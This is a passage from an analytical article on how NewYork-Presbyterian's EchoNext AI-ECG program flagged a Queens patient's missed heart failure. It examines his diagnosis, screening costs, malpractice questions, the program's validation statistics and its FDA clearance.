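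This calculation treats the findings as independent, which isn't quite true, and its ratios come from groups in which close to half the patients had heart failure. It also leaves out the raised marker, which would probably increase the chance, because the review gives no ratio for it. Still, the calculation suggests that both sides have overstated their case. Heart failure was not the most likely diagnosis on the published facts, so Elias is right that it would have been surprising. But a chance of roughly one in twelve is too high to ignore when the disease is this dangerous and a blood test could change the estimate so much.

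The patient's improvement on asthma treatment should not have reassured the doctors much. A failing heart can make the airways swell and tighten, and a bronchodilator relaxes airway muscle whatever the cause of the tightening. The drug also widens blood vessels, which can briefly ease the heart's work. Some patients feel better just from sitting still for a few hours. The drug may also have relieved irritation from the smoke.

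The steroids could even have harmed him. They make the body retain salt and water, and Gottlieb and colleagues list them among the drugs that can trigger acute heart failure. There is no report that this happened to him.

One doctor who commented under Prasad's post made a sharper argument than Prasad did. The commenter said a doctor can't reasonably diagnose new asthma in a breathless 45-year-old without first ruling out heart failure. That rule is too strict, since asthma can begin in middle age, but a first attack at 45 deserves more suspicion than another attack in someone who has had asthma since childhood. The public accounts don't mention earlier asthma.

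### What LMNA disease does to an ECG

Given the patient's gene variant, his ECG may have contained a more specific clue. *LMNA* disease usually disturbs the heart's electrical system a few years to more than a decade before it weakens the heart's pumping (Peretto, Sala and colleagues, *Updated clinical overview on cardiac laminopathies*, 2018). Scar tissue forms in the wall between the ventricles, near the fibers that carry the electrical signal down from the upper chambers, and the signal slows.

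On an ECG, this slowing can lengthen the gap between the first small bump and the tall spike, which doctors call first-degree atrioventricular block. It can widen the spike too, if the signal reaches one ventricle late, which is called bundle branch block. Patients can also have extra beats from the ventricles, or atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting. Up to 92 percent of people with a disease-causing variant have abnormal heart rhythm or conduction after the age of 30.

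These signs are common in *LMNA* disease, but many patients don't have them. In *Clinical Features of LMNA-Related Cardiomyopathy in 18 Patients*, Ferradini, Cosma and colleagues (2021) found a delay between the upper and lower chambers in 10 of the 17 patients whose rhythm allowed the measurement. Nine of the 18 had a delay within the ventricles, usually a left bundle branch block. The group was small and came from one clinic, and its patients' hearts were on average much stronger than this patient's, with a mean ejection fraction of about 43 percent.

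There is no public information on whether this patient's ECG had any of these signs. A bundle branch block can look like coronary disease on an ECG, so it could explain the reading Kolata reports, but so could many other abnormalities.

A slightly long gap before the spike is common and usually harmless, and few emergency physicians would change their plans because of it. But a left bundle branch block in a breathless 45-year-old, especially with a raised marker, would make the discharge much harder to defend.

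An NT-proBNP blood test would also have been more useful than a troponin test. Peretto and colleagues write that troponin is an unreliable marker of *LMNA* disease, while NT-proBNP tends to rise as the ventricles weaken.

### How often emergency doctors miss heart failure

Mehran says that doctors see this kind of story all the time. To check that, researchers would have to follow patients whom emergency departments sent home after they came in short of breath, and count how many turned out to have heart failure. Studies of diagnostic tests offer only indirect evidence.

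The best clue comes from research on lung ultrasound, which reduced diagnostic errors in 8 percent of patients and cut the median time to diagnosis from 104.5 minutes to 5, according to *A Comparison of Different Guidelines for the Treatment of Acute Heart Failure*. Conventional assessment must therefore have been wrong in at least about one patient in twelve. But those errors presumably include false diagnoses of heart failure as well as missed cases. The doctors in that research were also considering heart failure, so the figure can't be applied to patients like this one, whose doctors settled on asthma.

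First episodes are probably harder to recognize. In one study that Gottlieb and colleagues cite, 73 percent of patients admitted with acute heart failure already had the diagnosis, so their doctors had a strong hint before the examination that this patient's doctors lacked. But Gottlieb and colleagues also report that in the PREDICA trial, an emergency physician's overall impression strongly predicted the correct diagnosis. Emergency doctors are generally good at recognizing heart failure, so Mehran's remark is plausible as an impression, though it is not a measured rate.

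### What it would cost to scan more people

Elias's point about cost depends on which patients the hospital would scan. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 emergency patients who have an ECG, 2,500 have an abnormal result and 1,500 are breathless. Of the breathless patients, 600 have an abnormal ECG, and 180 of those also have a raised cardiac marker. The illustrative price of an echocardiogram is $500.

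The comparison can include EchoNext because NewYork-Presbyterian has published the program's flag rate. Among nearly 85,000 patients who had had an ECG but never an echocardiogram, EchoNext rated about 9 percent as high risk. The group wasn't limited to emergency patients, so the rate in an emergency department could differ.

| Who gets an echocardiogram | Scans per 10,000 patients | Cost |
|---|---|---|
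| Everyone with an abnormal ECG | 2,500 | $1,250,000 |
| Everyone EchoNext flags | 900 | $450,000 |
| Breathless patients with an abnormal ECG and a raised marker | 180 | $90,000 |

Prasad's rule would require about one-fourteenth as many scans as the policy Elias calls unaffordable. Even if three times as many patients met Prasad's criteria, the hospital would do 540 scans, far fewer than 2,500. The true extra cost would be lower for all three rules because doctors already scan some of these patients. So Elias's argument doesn't justify sending this man home without a scan.

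Prasad's rule would have caught this patient cheaply, but it can't replace screening because it excludes anyone who isn't breathless or whose marker is normal. A hospital might therefore want EchoNext as well. In the hospital's study, about half of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of those had structural heart disease. At the same rates, screening 10,000 patients would lead to roughly 340 diagnoses. Prasad's rule would lead to at most 180, even if every person it selected were ill.

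Both men also leave out the cheaper tests. A doctor who is unsure about a breathless patient can order a natriuretic peptide blood test or do a bedside ultrasound of the heart, then order a full echocardiogram only if the result is worrying.

### Would it count as malpractice?

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice in the United States generally has to prove four things: that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury did real damage. Prasad's phrase "borderline malpractice" concerns the breach, and he says little about the other three.

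Duty is the easy part, because the doctors examined and treated the man.

To prove a breach, his lawyers would have to show that the doctors fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. The court would usually hear from expert witnesses, who would compare the doctors with other emergency physicians, not with Mehran's cardiologist in a quiet office. A crowded department might help explain a lapse, but it wouldn't necessarily excuse one.

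Careful doctors sometimes miss diagnoses, so a missed diagnosis isn't negligence in itself. With a cutoff of 100, BNP misses about 6 percent of acute heart failure. A doctor who ordered the test, got a low result, arranged a cardiology appointment and sent the patient home could have been wrong about this man and still have practiced well. Guidelines can be evidence of what competent doctors do, but they don't determine whether a doctor was negligent. Silvers and colleagues say their policy is not intended as a legal standard of care.

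On the published facts, a lawyer for the patient would have a reasonable case for breach, because the doctors had two abnormal heart tests and there is no public sign that they followed up either one. Causation would be harder to prove. The patient had his echocardiogram about a week after the visit, and a heart with an ejection fraction of 10 percent had almost certainly been failing for much longer than that. A scan on the day of the visit would have shown the same weak heart, and with the same gene variant he would very probably still have needed a transplant.

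Research on delayed treatment does little to change this. Gottlieb and colleagues cite data in which the odds of death rose by 6.8 percent with every six hours of delay. JournalFeed's *New ACEP Policy on Acute Heart Failure* reports a much smaller effect, a 1 percent rise in the odds of dying in the hospital and no difference in deaths at 30 days. Neither finding comes from people who spent a week at home, and this patient survived. He could claim for a week of avoidable breathlessness and for any harm from the steroids. He also ran a serious risk of sudden death that week, but that is much harder to claim for because courts generally award damages for injuries that happened.

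Prasad predicts a lawsuit more carefully than he makes the rest of his accusation. He suspects that the patient could have sued if EchoNext had *not* flagged the ECG. The strength of that suit would have depended heavily on what happened to the patient. If he had died suddenly a month later, his family could have argued that a scan would have led to an implanted defibrillator, which Peretto and colleagues call the only reliable protection against sudden death in *LMNA* disease. If he had returned to the hospital after a week and been diagnosed then, the case would have been about as weak as it is now. A settlement wouldn't prove negligence, since hospitals sometimes settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

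The most important fact missing from the public accounts is whether the doctors measured a natriuretic peptide, because a low result would be strong evidence in their defense. The next most important are how much the cardiac marker rose and how it changed over time, how the ECG compared with any earlier one, and what the discharge instructions were. If the patient told the doctors he was coughing up blood, they would have to explain why they diagnosed asthma.

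### When a program raises the alarm

An AI flag could change the legal position of everyone who sees it. If the emergency doctors had received EchoNext's warning before the discharge, they would have had a third, time-stamped sign of heart trouble, and a jury would probably find it harder to forgive them for ignoring all three. If only the research team received the warning, it would have little bearing on what the emergency doctors should have known, but it would raise the question of how quickly the team had to reach the patient once someone at the hospital knew he had gone home at high risk. If he had died while waiting for the callback, his family could have had a stronger case about that delay than about the original visit.

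In February 2025, no one could reasonably blame a doctor elsewhere for not using EchoNext, which was still being tested. Now that the program has FDA clearance and is free through OpenEvidence, a future patient's lawyer might argue that a competent doctor would have run the ECG through it. That argument would be weak while few emergency departments use the program and stronger if most did.

Emergency clinicians were already worried about this before the patient's visit. *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of a Deep Learning Model for Automated Screening* (Peck, Tabuena and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 52 emergency clinicians and 102 patients at one urban academic medical center. The patients responded between July and October 2024. The clinicians read about a hypothetical patient whose ECG had triggered an EchoNext alert, then answered questions about trust, usefulness and their concerns.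 Elias co-wrote the paper.

Three-quarters of the clinicians said they would trust the tool's recommendations, 85 percent thought it would reduce missed diagnoses, and 63 percent were confident it would improve patients' outcomes. But 86 percent were concerned about legal liability, and 95 percent worried about follow-up. These are opinions from a small group at one center, and they can't show whether such alerts lead to lawsuits.

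Of the patients surveyed, 84 percent were comfortable with the hospital contacting them after an emergency visit to schedule an ultrasound that AI had recommended. The share comfortable with AI identifying possible heart disease rose from 72 percent to 94 percent if a physician also reviewed the recommendation. The respondents had come in with non-urgent complaints and had a median age of 34, so they may have been more comfortable than sicker or older people would be.

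## What EchoNext does and how well it has been shown to work

There is fairly convincing evidence that EchoNext can identify people with diseased hearts, and that it does so better than cardiologists who have only the ECG. There is much less evidence on breathless patients whom an emergency doctor has already examined, who are the patients Prasad's argument concerns.

### From a ten-second recording to a risk estimate

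A standard ECG records the heart from 12 angles, called leads. *EchoNext* (Elias and Finer, 2026), a guide to a public dataset drawn from the program's training data, describes each recording as ten seconds long, with 250 measurements a second for each lead, or 30,000 numbers in all. Software filters the signal, trims extreme values and puts the rest on a common scale.

According to NewYork-Presbyterian, the program also receives seven other values: age, sex, the rates at which the upper and lower chambers beat, and three timings from the EKG. The PR interval runs from the start of the first small bump to the start of the tall spike. The QRS duration is how long the spike lasts. The corrected QT interval runs from the start of the spike to the end of the last bump, adjusted for heart rate.

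EchoNext receives no information about symptoms, smoking or blood tests, so the wildfire smoke, the relief from the inhaler and the raised cardiac marker did not affect its rating.

EchoNext is a convolutional neural network, which slides small sets of numbers, called filters, along the EKG signal to find where it has certain shapes. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1 can detect sharp peaks. The network multiplies three neighboring measurements by these weights and adds the results. A sudden peak of 0, 1, 0 gives 2, while a flat stretch of 1, 1, 1 and a steady slope of 1, 2, 3 both give 0.

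A real network has many filters, and nobody sets their weights by hand. Later layers apply more filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as a spike that is unusually low in one lead and wide in another. The network combines the final results with the seven other values and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each condition. The public version of EchoNext has 12 outputs, one for structural heart disease in general and 11 for its components.

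The developers trained the network on hundreds of thousands of ECGs from patients who had also had an echocardiogram. They used the echocardiogram results to label each ECG with a set of yes-or-no answers, and Elias and Finer give the thresholds for these labels. Whenever the network's output was wrong, the training software adjusted the network's weights slightly to reduce the error.

| Condition | Counts as disease from |
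|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | Ejection fraction of 45% or less |
| Thick left ventricular wall | 1.3 centimeters |
| Weak right ventricle | Moderately reduced pumping |
| Narrowed aortic valve | Moderate narrowing |
| Leak in any of the four valves | Moderate leak |
| Fluid around the heart | Moderate amount |
| High pressure in the lung arteries | 45 mmHg, or a backward jet of 3.2 meters per second through the tricuspid valve |

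For training, a patient who met any one of these criteria counted as having structural heart disease. The man in Queens, with an ejection fraction of 10 percent, easily met the first criterion.

The labels have some weaknesses. An ECG counted as positive if the patient had an abnormal echocardiogram within the following year, and a heart can change in that time. Two technicians can also measure the same heart's ejection fraction at 44 and 47 percent, which fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. The dataset includes only people whose doctors had ordered an echocardiogram, usually because they suspected a problem, so the program learned to tell sick from healthy only within that group.

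### Why an electrical recording reflects the heart's structure

The voltage an ECG measures can reflect problems with valves and pumping, because a diseased heart changes shape and the signal then takes a different path through it. A thicker wall has more muscle and usually produces a taller spike. The signal takes longer to cross a stretched chamber, and scar tissue slows or blocks it. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* gives the example of narrowed and leaking valves, which overload the heart with pressure or blood. This can enlarge the left chambers, delay the signal and alter the last wave of each heartbeat.

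Elias often says that medical schools teach doctors they can't detect structural heart disease from an ECG. This is a slight exaggeration, because doctors have long looked for signs of a thick ventricle or a stretched atrium. But many patients don't have these signs, and many healthy people do. Weak pumping has no standard sign of its own, according to *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026). A neural network can weigh dozens of small deviations at once, which is hard to do by eye.

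### What the developers tested

The main evidence for EchoNext is *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI*, which Poterucha, Jing and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2025, with Elias as senior author. The study used records from eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system.

Sources disagree about how much data EchoNext was trained on. NewYork-Presbyterian wrote in its announcement of the FDA clearance that the developers trained the program on more than 700,000 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms, while Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* gives more than 1.2 million. The breakdown in AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025) explains most of the difference. The larger figure covers all 1,245,273 pairs the developers collected, from 230,318 patients, but they trained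 the program on only 796,816 pairs from 149,819 of those patients. They used one ECG from each of the other patients for tuning and testing. "More than 700,000" is an odd way to describe nearly 800,000, so the version the FDA cleared may have had a slightly different training set.

The developers were right to divide the data by patient. Otherwise, ECGs from the same patient could have been in both the training and test data, and the program could have scored well partly by recognizing the patient.

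On the test patients, EchoNext had an AUROC of about 0.85. This means it would give a randomly chosen patient with structural heart disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 85% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect program would have 1. EchoNext was better at detecting a weak right ventricle (0.91) or left ventricle (0.90) than thick heart walls (0.77). This patient's main problem was therefore one that it detects relatively well.

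Those figures come from the health system where the developers built the program. In other health systems, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.80 (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026, *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*). Medical programs often perform worse in new hospitals, and the lower range is a better guide to what another hospital should expect.

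### The contest with the cardiologists

The developers also compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists. The program scored 77 percent. The cardiologists scored 64 percent on their own and 69 percent when they could see the program's result.

AJMC reports that EchoNext classified 77.3 percent of the ECGs correctly (its accuracy) and detected 72.6 percent of the patients with structural heart disease (its sensitivity), so it missed more than a quarter of them. It correctly left 80.7 percent of the patients without disease unflagged (its specificity). NewYork-Presbyterian instead describes the 77 percent as the share of structural heart problems that EchoNext identified, which would be its sensitivity.

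Some accounts also overstate the size of the test. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) and the hospital's 2026 press release both mention 3,200 ECGs, but Pérez and Bordallo's *AI can detect heart conditions from electrocardiograms with greater accuracy than cardiologists* gives the number as 150. The 3,200 are readings, half of them with AI help and half without.

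The published percentages are consistent with a set of 150 ECGs, 62 from patients with disease and 88 from patients without. If so, EchoNext was right about 45 of the 62 and 71 of the 88, or 77 percent overall. With so few ECGs, that score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The cardiologists scored 64 percent, only five points more than they would have scored by answering "no disease" every time, although they did identify some of the patients with disease.

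This was a test of reading ECGs more than of diagnosing patients. Pérez and Bordallo point out that the cardiologists had no medical history and could not examine anyone. EchoNext was built for this one task, which the cardiologists had been taught was impossible. The result supports Elias's claim that an ECG contains information cardiologists don't extract from it. It can't show that the program would have outperformed a doctor in Queens who also knew that the patient was breathless and had a raised cardiac marker.

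The cardiologists who saw the program's result still did worse than the program alone, so they must often have overruled it when it was right. An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In the SAGE trial, a research team called patients back, which avoided the problem of doctors not acting on alerts.

### The run on 85,000 patients

In a second test, the developers ran EchoNext for eight months on the nearly 85,000 patients mentioned earlier, none of whom had ever had an echocardiogram. It rated 9 percent of them, more than 7,500 people, as high risk. Over the next year, 55 percent of the high-risk group had a first echocardiogram. Nearly three-quarters of those scans showed disease, about twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram.

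This was a silent deployment, and the patients' doctors did not know that EchoNext was running, according to NewYork-Presbyterian. The program's alerts therefore did not lead to these scans. Physics World's summary could suggest that they did, and the confusion may come from a separate trial called DISCOVERY, in which the researchers enrolled patients with their written consent.

Because the run was silent, it also shows what doctors did without the model's help. They sent more than half of the high-risk patients for an echocardiogram within a year, which gives Prasad some support. But a year is a long time to wait with a failing heart, and the other 3,400 or so patients had no echocardiogram.

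Nobody knows how many of those 3,400 were ill. Doctors presumably scanned the patients who worried them most, so the rest were probably healthier. The possible range is wide:

- If none of the unscanned patients had disease, EchoNext was right about roughly 3,050 of 7,500 people, or 41 percent.
- If they had disease as often as the scanned patients, it was right about nearly three-quarters.

The truth is probably between these two cases. NewYork-Presbyterian assumes the second when it estimates that scanning everyone would have found about 2,000 more patients with disease, although at that rate the number would be closer to 2,500. The run also can't show how many sick patients EchoNext missed, because most people it rated as lower risk presumably never had a scan either.

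### How often an alert is right

The share of flagged patients who have the disease is the positive predictive value. It depends on the program's sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of people tested who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top of the fraction is the sick people whom the program flags. The bottom adds the healthy people whom it flags by mistake.

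The FDA's clearance documents (2026) include test results for the product now on sale. The company tested it on 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada, all of whom had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other. Sensitivity was 73.7 percent and specificity 75.2 percent. About 35 percent of the patients had structural heart disease, and the positive predictive value was 61.6 percent. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to groups in which a smaller share of patients have the disease.

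| Prevalence | Sick people flagged per 1,000 | Healthy people flagged per 1,000 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 258 | 161 | 62% |
| 20% | 147 | 198 | 43% |
| 10% | 74 | 223 | 25% |
| 5% | 37 | 236 | 14% |

At a prevalence of 5 percent, six out of seven alerts would be false alarms. The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on prevalence. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate ECG programs, that the AUROC can stay deceptively high for rare diseases while most alerts are wrong. They want researchers to also report predictive values whenever a program has a specific use.

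The FDA figures also seem inconsistent with the silent run. A program with a specificity of 75 percent flags a quarter of healthy people, yet EchoNext flagged only 9 percent of the 85,000 patients. The developers probably used a stricter cutoff for "high risk" in that run. The patients were also likely healthier than those in the FDA test, which would have reduced false alarms. Either way, a hospital that buys EchoNext shouldn't assume that three-quarters of its alerts will be right.

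If the specificity of 75 percent held in an emergency department, the cleared product would flag at least 2,500 of every 10,000 patients. That is at least as many as the 2,500 scans in the earlier cost comparison for following up every abnormal ECG, the policy Elias rejected as unaffordable. A stricter cutoff would flag fewer patients but miss more disease.

### An independent test of the public version

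Otabor and colleagues, who did not help develop EchoNext, tested EchoNext-Mini, a smaller version that the developers had released with a dataset of 100,000 ECGs from 36,286 patients. EchoNext-Mini has the same basic design as the full program but was trained on far less data, so its results don't directly measure how well the FDA-cleared product performs.

The researchers ran EchoNext-Mini on ECGs from 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, without retraining it. Each patient had an echocardiogram within a year after the ECG, and 47 percent had structural heart disease. The AUROC for detecting structural heart disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on the developers' test set. For detecting an ejection fraction of 45 percent or less, it was 0.835. Among the 13,191 patients whose ECGs came from emergency visits or other acute presentations, the AUROC for structural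 heart disease was 0.785, almost the same as for the whole group.

This is good evidence that the approach works outside New York. The researchers first reproduced the developers' published results on the original test set, so the lower score in Boston comes from differences in patients and records rather than a mistake in running the program.

They also checked its calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a program gives each of 100 people a 40 percent chance of disease, about 40 of them should have it. The overall estimate was close, but the estimates for individual conditions were far too high.

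| Condition | Average predicted chance | Patients who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 44% | 47% |
| Ejection fraction of 45% or less | 40% | 16% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 40% | 5% |
| Fluid around the heart | 39% | 0.6% |

The same thing happened on the developers' own test set, so the problem is in the released program, not the Boston data. Its estimates don't account for how rare each condition is. They can still rank patients correctly, because adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change their order.

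To correct a prediction, the user multiplies the predicted odds of each condition by the odds of that condition in the training data. For example, suppose one in five patients in the training data had a weak left ventricle, which is odds of 1 to 4. A predicted chance of 40 percent is odds of 2 to 3, so the corrected odds are 1 to 6, or a chance of about 14 percent. This correction fixed most of the problem in Boston without any new echocardiograms.

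Otabor and colleagues then considered a hospital that could scan only a tenth of these patients. If it chose those with the highest scores, 90 percent of the scans would show disease, and it would find 19 percent of all cases. Choosing at random would find 10 percent. Doctors don't choose at random, so the true gain would be smaller. Unlike the man in Queens, all of these patients had already been sent for an echocardiogram.

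### Breathless patients at the Mayo Clinic

The study closest to this patient's situation tested a Mayo Clinic program, not EchoNext. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram to Evaluate Patients With Dyspnea*, Yu, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran the program on stored ECGs from 2,412 people who had come to the emergency department short of breath, then compared its results with the cause of breathlessness in their medical records. The program estimates how well the left ventricle relaxes and fills, on a scale from normal to grade 3. Grades 2 and 3 suggest raised pressure in the heart.

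The heart was the cause in 14 percent of patients with a normal result, 21 percent with grade 1, 62 percent with grade 2 and 83 percent with grade 3. An ECG program can therefore help separate heart trouble from lung trouble in an emergency department. But the heart was still the cause in about one in seven patients with a normal result, which is too many to send someone home on that result alone.

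The study's summary statistics conflict with its patient counts. Yu and colleagues report a sensitivity of 93 percent, a specificity of 14 percent and an AUROC of 0.63, which would make the program nearly useless. The counts give a much better result. Of the 966 patients with a cardiac cause, 785 had grade 2 or 3, a sensitivity of 81 percent. Of the 1,446 others, 986 had a normal result or grade 1, a specificity of 68 percent. The counts match the percentages for each grade, so they are probably right, but Yu and colleagues should explain the difference.

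Even on the better figures, the program isn't an obvious replacement for the quick tests the emergency department already has. Lung ultrasound did better on both measures in the pooled studies that Silvers and colleagues summarize. But the two sets of figures cover different patients and diseases, and Yu and colleagues did not compare their program with ultrasound or BNP. Their patients were also very different from a 45-year-old with no known heart disease. Their median age was 70, and more than half had a history of heart failure.

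### Why the program flagged this ECG

Researchers can get some idea of what a network responds to by blanking out part of an ECG and measuring how much the score changes. The wearable ECG study did this for a different program and found that the tall spike mattered most for detecting weak pumping. For detecting a narrowed mitral valve, the first small bump mattered too, which makes sense because that disease stretches the left atrium.

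As Sarathy noted, such a map doesn't show why a stretch mattered. Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) that the highlighted stretches often don't match anything a doctor would recognize.

Zhou and colleagues tried a different kind of program, one whose reasoning people can inspect. A neural network first estimated the chance of each of 71 conventional ECG diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation or bundle branch block. A simple statistical model then added up separate contributions from each diagnosis and from the seven basic values that EchoNext uses. On the public EchoNext test set, the program had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.820 for EchoNext-Mini. It did at least as well, though the difference is too small to mean much.

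The seven basic values alone, which are age, sex and a handful of measurements that ECG machines print automatically, gave an AUROC of 0.748, so they provide much of the program's ability to rank patients. Most of the rest seems to come from patterns that cardiologists already have names for. This weakens Elias's claim that EchoNext detects what the human eye can't, at least as a general description, because the program may rely more on combining familiar signs consistently than on finding invisible ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the network that estimates the 71 diagnoses could itself be picking up details too faint for a doctor to see.

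None of this explains the result for one man. EchoNext received his heart rate, which was fast and may have raised his score, while his age probably lowered it. NewYork-Presbyterian could investigate by rerunning the program with parts of his ECG blanked out or his recorded heart rate changed. Prasad's case would be stronger if the score depended mostly on an abnormality that Hagopian and Mandrola could see, and Elias's would be stronger if the score stayed high without that abnormality.

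### What the FDA cleared

The FDA gave EchoNext clearance, which has a lower standard than the "FDA Approval" announced in NewYork-Presbyterian's headline. The FDA approves high-risk devices after reviewing evidence that they are safe and effective. It clears a lower-risk device if the maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For EchoNext, the existing device was Viz HCM, a program that checks an ECG for a single disease.

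The FDA classes EchoNext as notification software. It can flag suspected structural heart disease in adults without pacemakers, for use alongside ordinary care. When it flags a patient, it may also indicate one or more of six specific problems. The company's test results vary a lot across these six.

| Problem | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | 80.1% | 80.4% | 34.8% |
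| Weak right ventricle | 76.8% | 82.5% | 12.1% |
| High pressure in the lung arteries | 64.1% | 81.1% | 25.3% |
| Leaking valve | 58.2% | 83.9% | 42.2% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 54.9% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
| Severely thickened left ventricle | 48.2% | 81.3% | 14.2% |

The program detected four out of five weak left ventricles, and it probably does better with hearts as weak as this patient's. But it missed nearly half of the narrowed aortic valves and more than half of the severely thickened ventricles. When it indicated a weak left ventricle, it was right about one time in three.

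Under the clearance, doctors therefore should not rely on EchoNext to make or confirm a diagnosis, or use a negative result to rule out further tests. In the company's test, about 15 percent of the patients EchoNext didn't flag had structural heart disease. Elias's statement that doctors can use EchoNext to "diagnose" conditions the eye can't see goes beyond the clearance.

The company's summary calls the test "retrospective" in one place and describes the patients as "prospectively enrolled" in another. The test was more likely retrospective, since doctors had ordered the ECGs and echocardiograms as part of ordinary care. It measured how well the program's output matched the echocardiograms, but did not examine whether patients lived longer or felt better because of an alert.

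### Was it the first?

NewYork-Presbyterian called EchoNext's clearance the world's first FDA clearance for AI that detects hidden heart disease from an ECG, which is wrong as worded. The FDA had already authorized Viz HCM, the product it compared EchoNext to, which flags signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle that often goes unnoticed. *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG* (Shryock, 2026) also mentions other ECG programs that had recently won clearance or support for reimbursement.

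EchoNext could well be the first cleared program to cover such a broad range of structural heart disease with one alert, and the FDA documents are consistent with that. But researchers had already published a program in 2022, called rECHOmmend, that predicted a combination of structural heart diseases from ECGs. It had an AUROC of 0.91, according to the review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*. That doesn't show it is better than EchoNext, because its developers tested it on different patients and defined disease differently.

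Another program already on the market, from Bunkerhill Health, targeted this patient's condition more directly. It flags an ejection fraction of 40 percent or less from a standard ECG, and it had FDA clearance by June 2, 2026, six days before EchoNext did (Hodson 2026, *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG*).

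## What one patient's recovery can show

This patient's case shows that EchoNext can lead doctors to a disease they have missed, but not how often that happens, how much it costs or whether patients live longer as a result. Randomized trials of other, similar programs have found a few extra diagnoses for every thousand ECGs, and their evidence on deaths is mixed.

### What the case establishes

The man in Queens had an echocardiogram because EchoNext flagged his ECG, and nobody has suggested another reason for the scan. The program very probably led to an earlier diagnosis, unless the emergency doctors had already booked a cardiology visit that is missing from the public accounts. The case also shows that a hospital can run such a system on ordinary ECGs and reach a patient who has already gone home.

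A few recoveries can sometimes prove that a treatment works, if doctors know what would have happened without it. When doctors first gave insulin to children with type 1 diabetes in 1922, they didn't need a trial to see that it worked, because such children had almost always died and these ones recovered. Nobody knows what would have happened to this man without EchoNext. He was rescued by a heart transplant, which everyone agrees can save lives, and EchoNext affected only the timing of his diagnosis.

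The authors also chose this patient because his case ended well. They would not have written about a man who took a day off work for an echocardiogram that turned out to be normal, or a woman whom the program rated as low risk and who came back a month later with heart failure. Published successes therefore don't show how often the program succeeds.

### The patients nobody has counted

The article is about one patient whom EchoNext flagged. If EchoNext flagged 9 percent of the 54,000 patients Elias describes, the same share as in the silent run, it flagged nearly 4,900 people.

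To judge the program, a reader would need to know what happened to the other patients it flagged. Some presumably had a scan that found disease, and others a normal scan. Some probably never had a scan, perhaps because they felt better or didn't answer the phone. Among the roughly 49,000 people the program didn't flag, some were surely ill. None of these counts is public.

As in the silent run, the missed patients are the hardest to count. Researchers can estimate their number by scanning some of the unflagged patients too. UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026) describes a study in Kenya that did this with a different ECG program. Of nearly 6,000 patients, 1,444 also had an echocardiogram. The published percentages imply that about 204 of them had a weak left ventricle, and that the program missed nine of these and falsely flagged about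 255 of the other 1,240. EchoNext looks for many more conditions, so its results could be quite different, but the SAGE team could use the same method.

Some false alarms may be early warnings. In the early research on detecting weak hearts from ECGs, flagged patients with a normal ejection fraction were more likely than others to develop a weak heart later, according to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*. But a patient would benefit from an early warning only if a doctor kept checking, and those repeat scans cost money too.

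### Did the program save his life?

Kolata's article opens with the claim that AI most likely saved the man's life. That is true only if he would probably have died without the flag. His illness could have gone roughly three ways.

The patient would most likely have returned to a hospital within weeks or months, more breathless than before. He got worse even on heart failure drugs, so he is unlikely to have done better on an inhaler. He had also sought help after only four days of symptoms, which suggests he wouldn't have stayed at home for long. On a second visit, the doctors would have known that the asthma treatment had failed.

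Trials of similar programs give this some support, because they show how often doctors find the disease without an alert. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021) compared US clinicians who saw a program's results with others who didn't. Within 90 days, clinicians with the results had diagnosed a weak heart in 19.5 percent of the patients the program flagged, compared with 14.5 percent for clinicians without them. Clinicians without the results therefore found the condition about three-quarters as often.

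The sickest patients may depend on alerts even less. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested alerts on hospital inpatients in Taiwan. The alerts led to more diagnoses of ejection fractions between 31 and 40 percent but made no significant difference to diagnoses of severely weak hearts, probably because doctors already find most of those. This man's ejection fraction was 10 percent, but one set of doctors had just missed his condition, so he may have been harder to diagnose than most.

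He could also have died suddenly before he got back. Cardiologists treat male sex and an ejection fraction below 45 percent as warning signs in people with *LMNA* variants, and both applied to him. But even at a pessimistic 20 percent a year, his chance of sudden death over three months would have been only about 5 percent.

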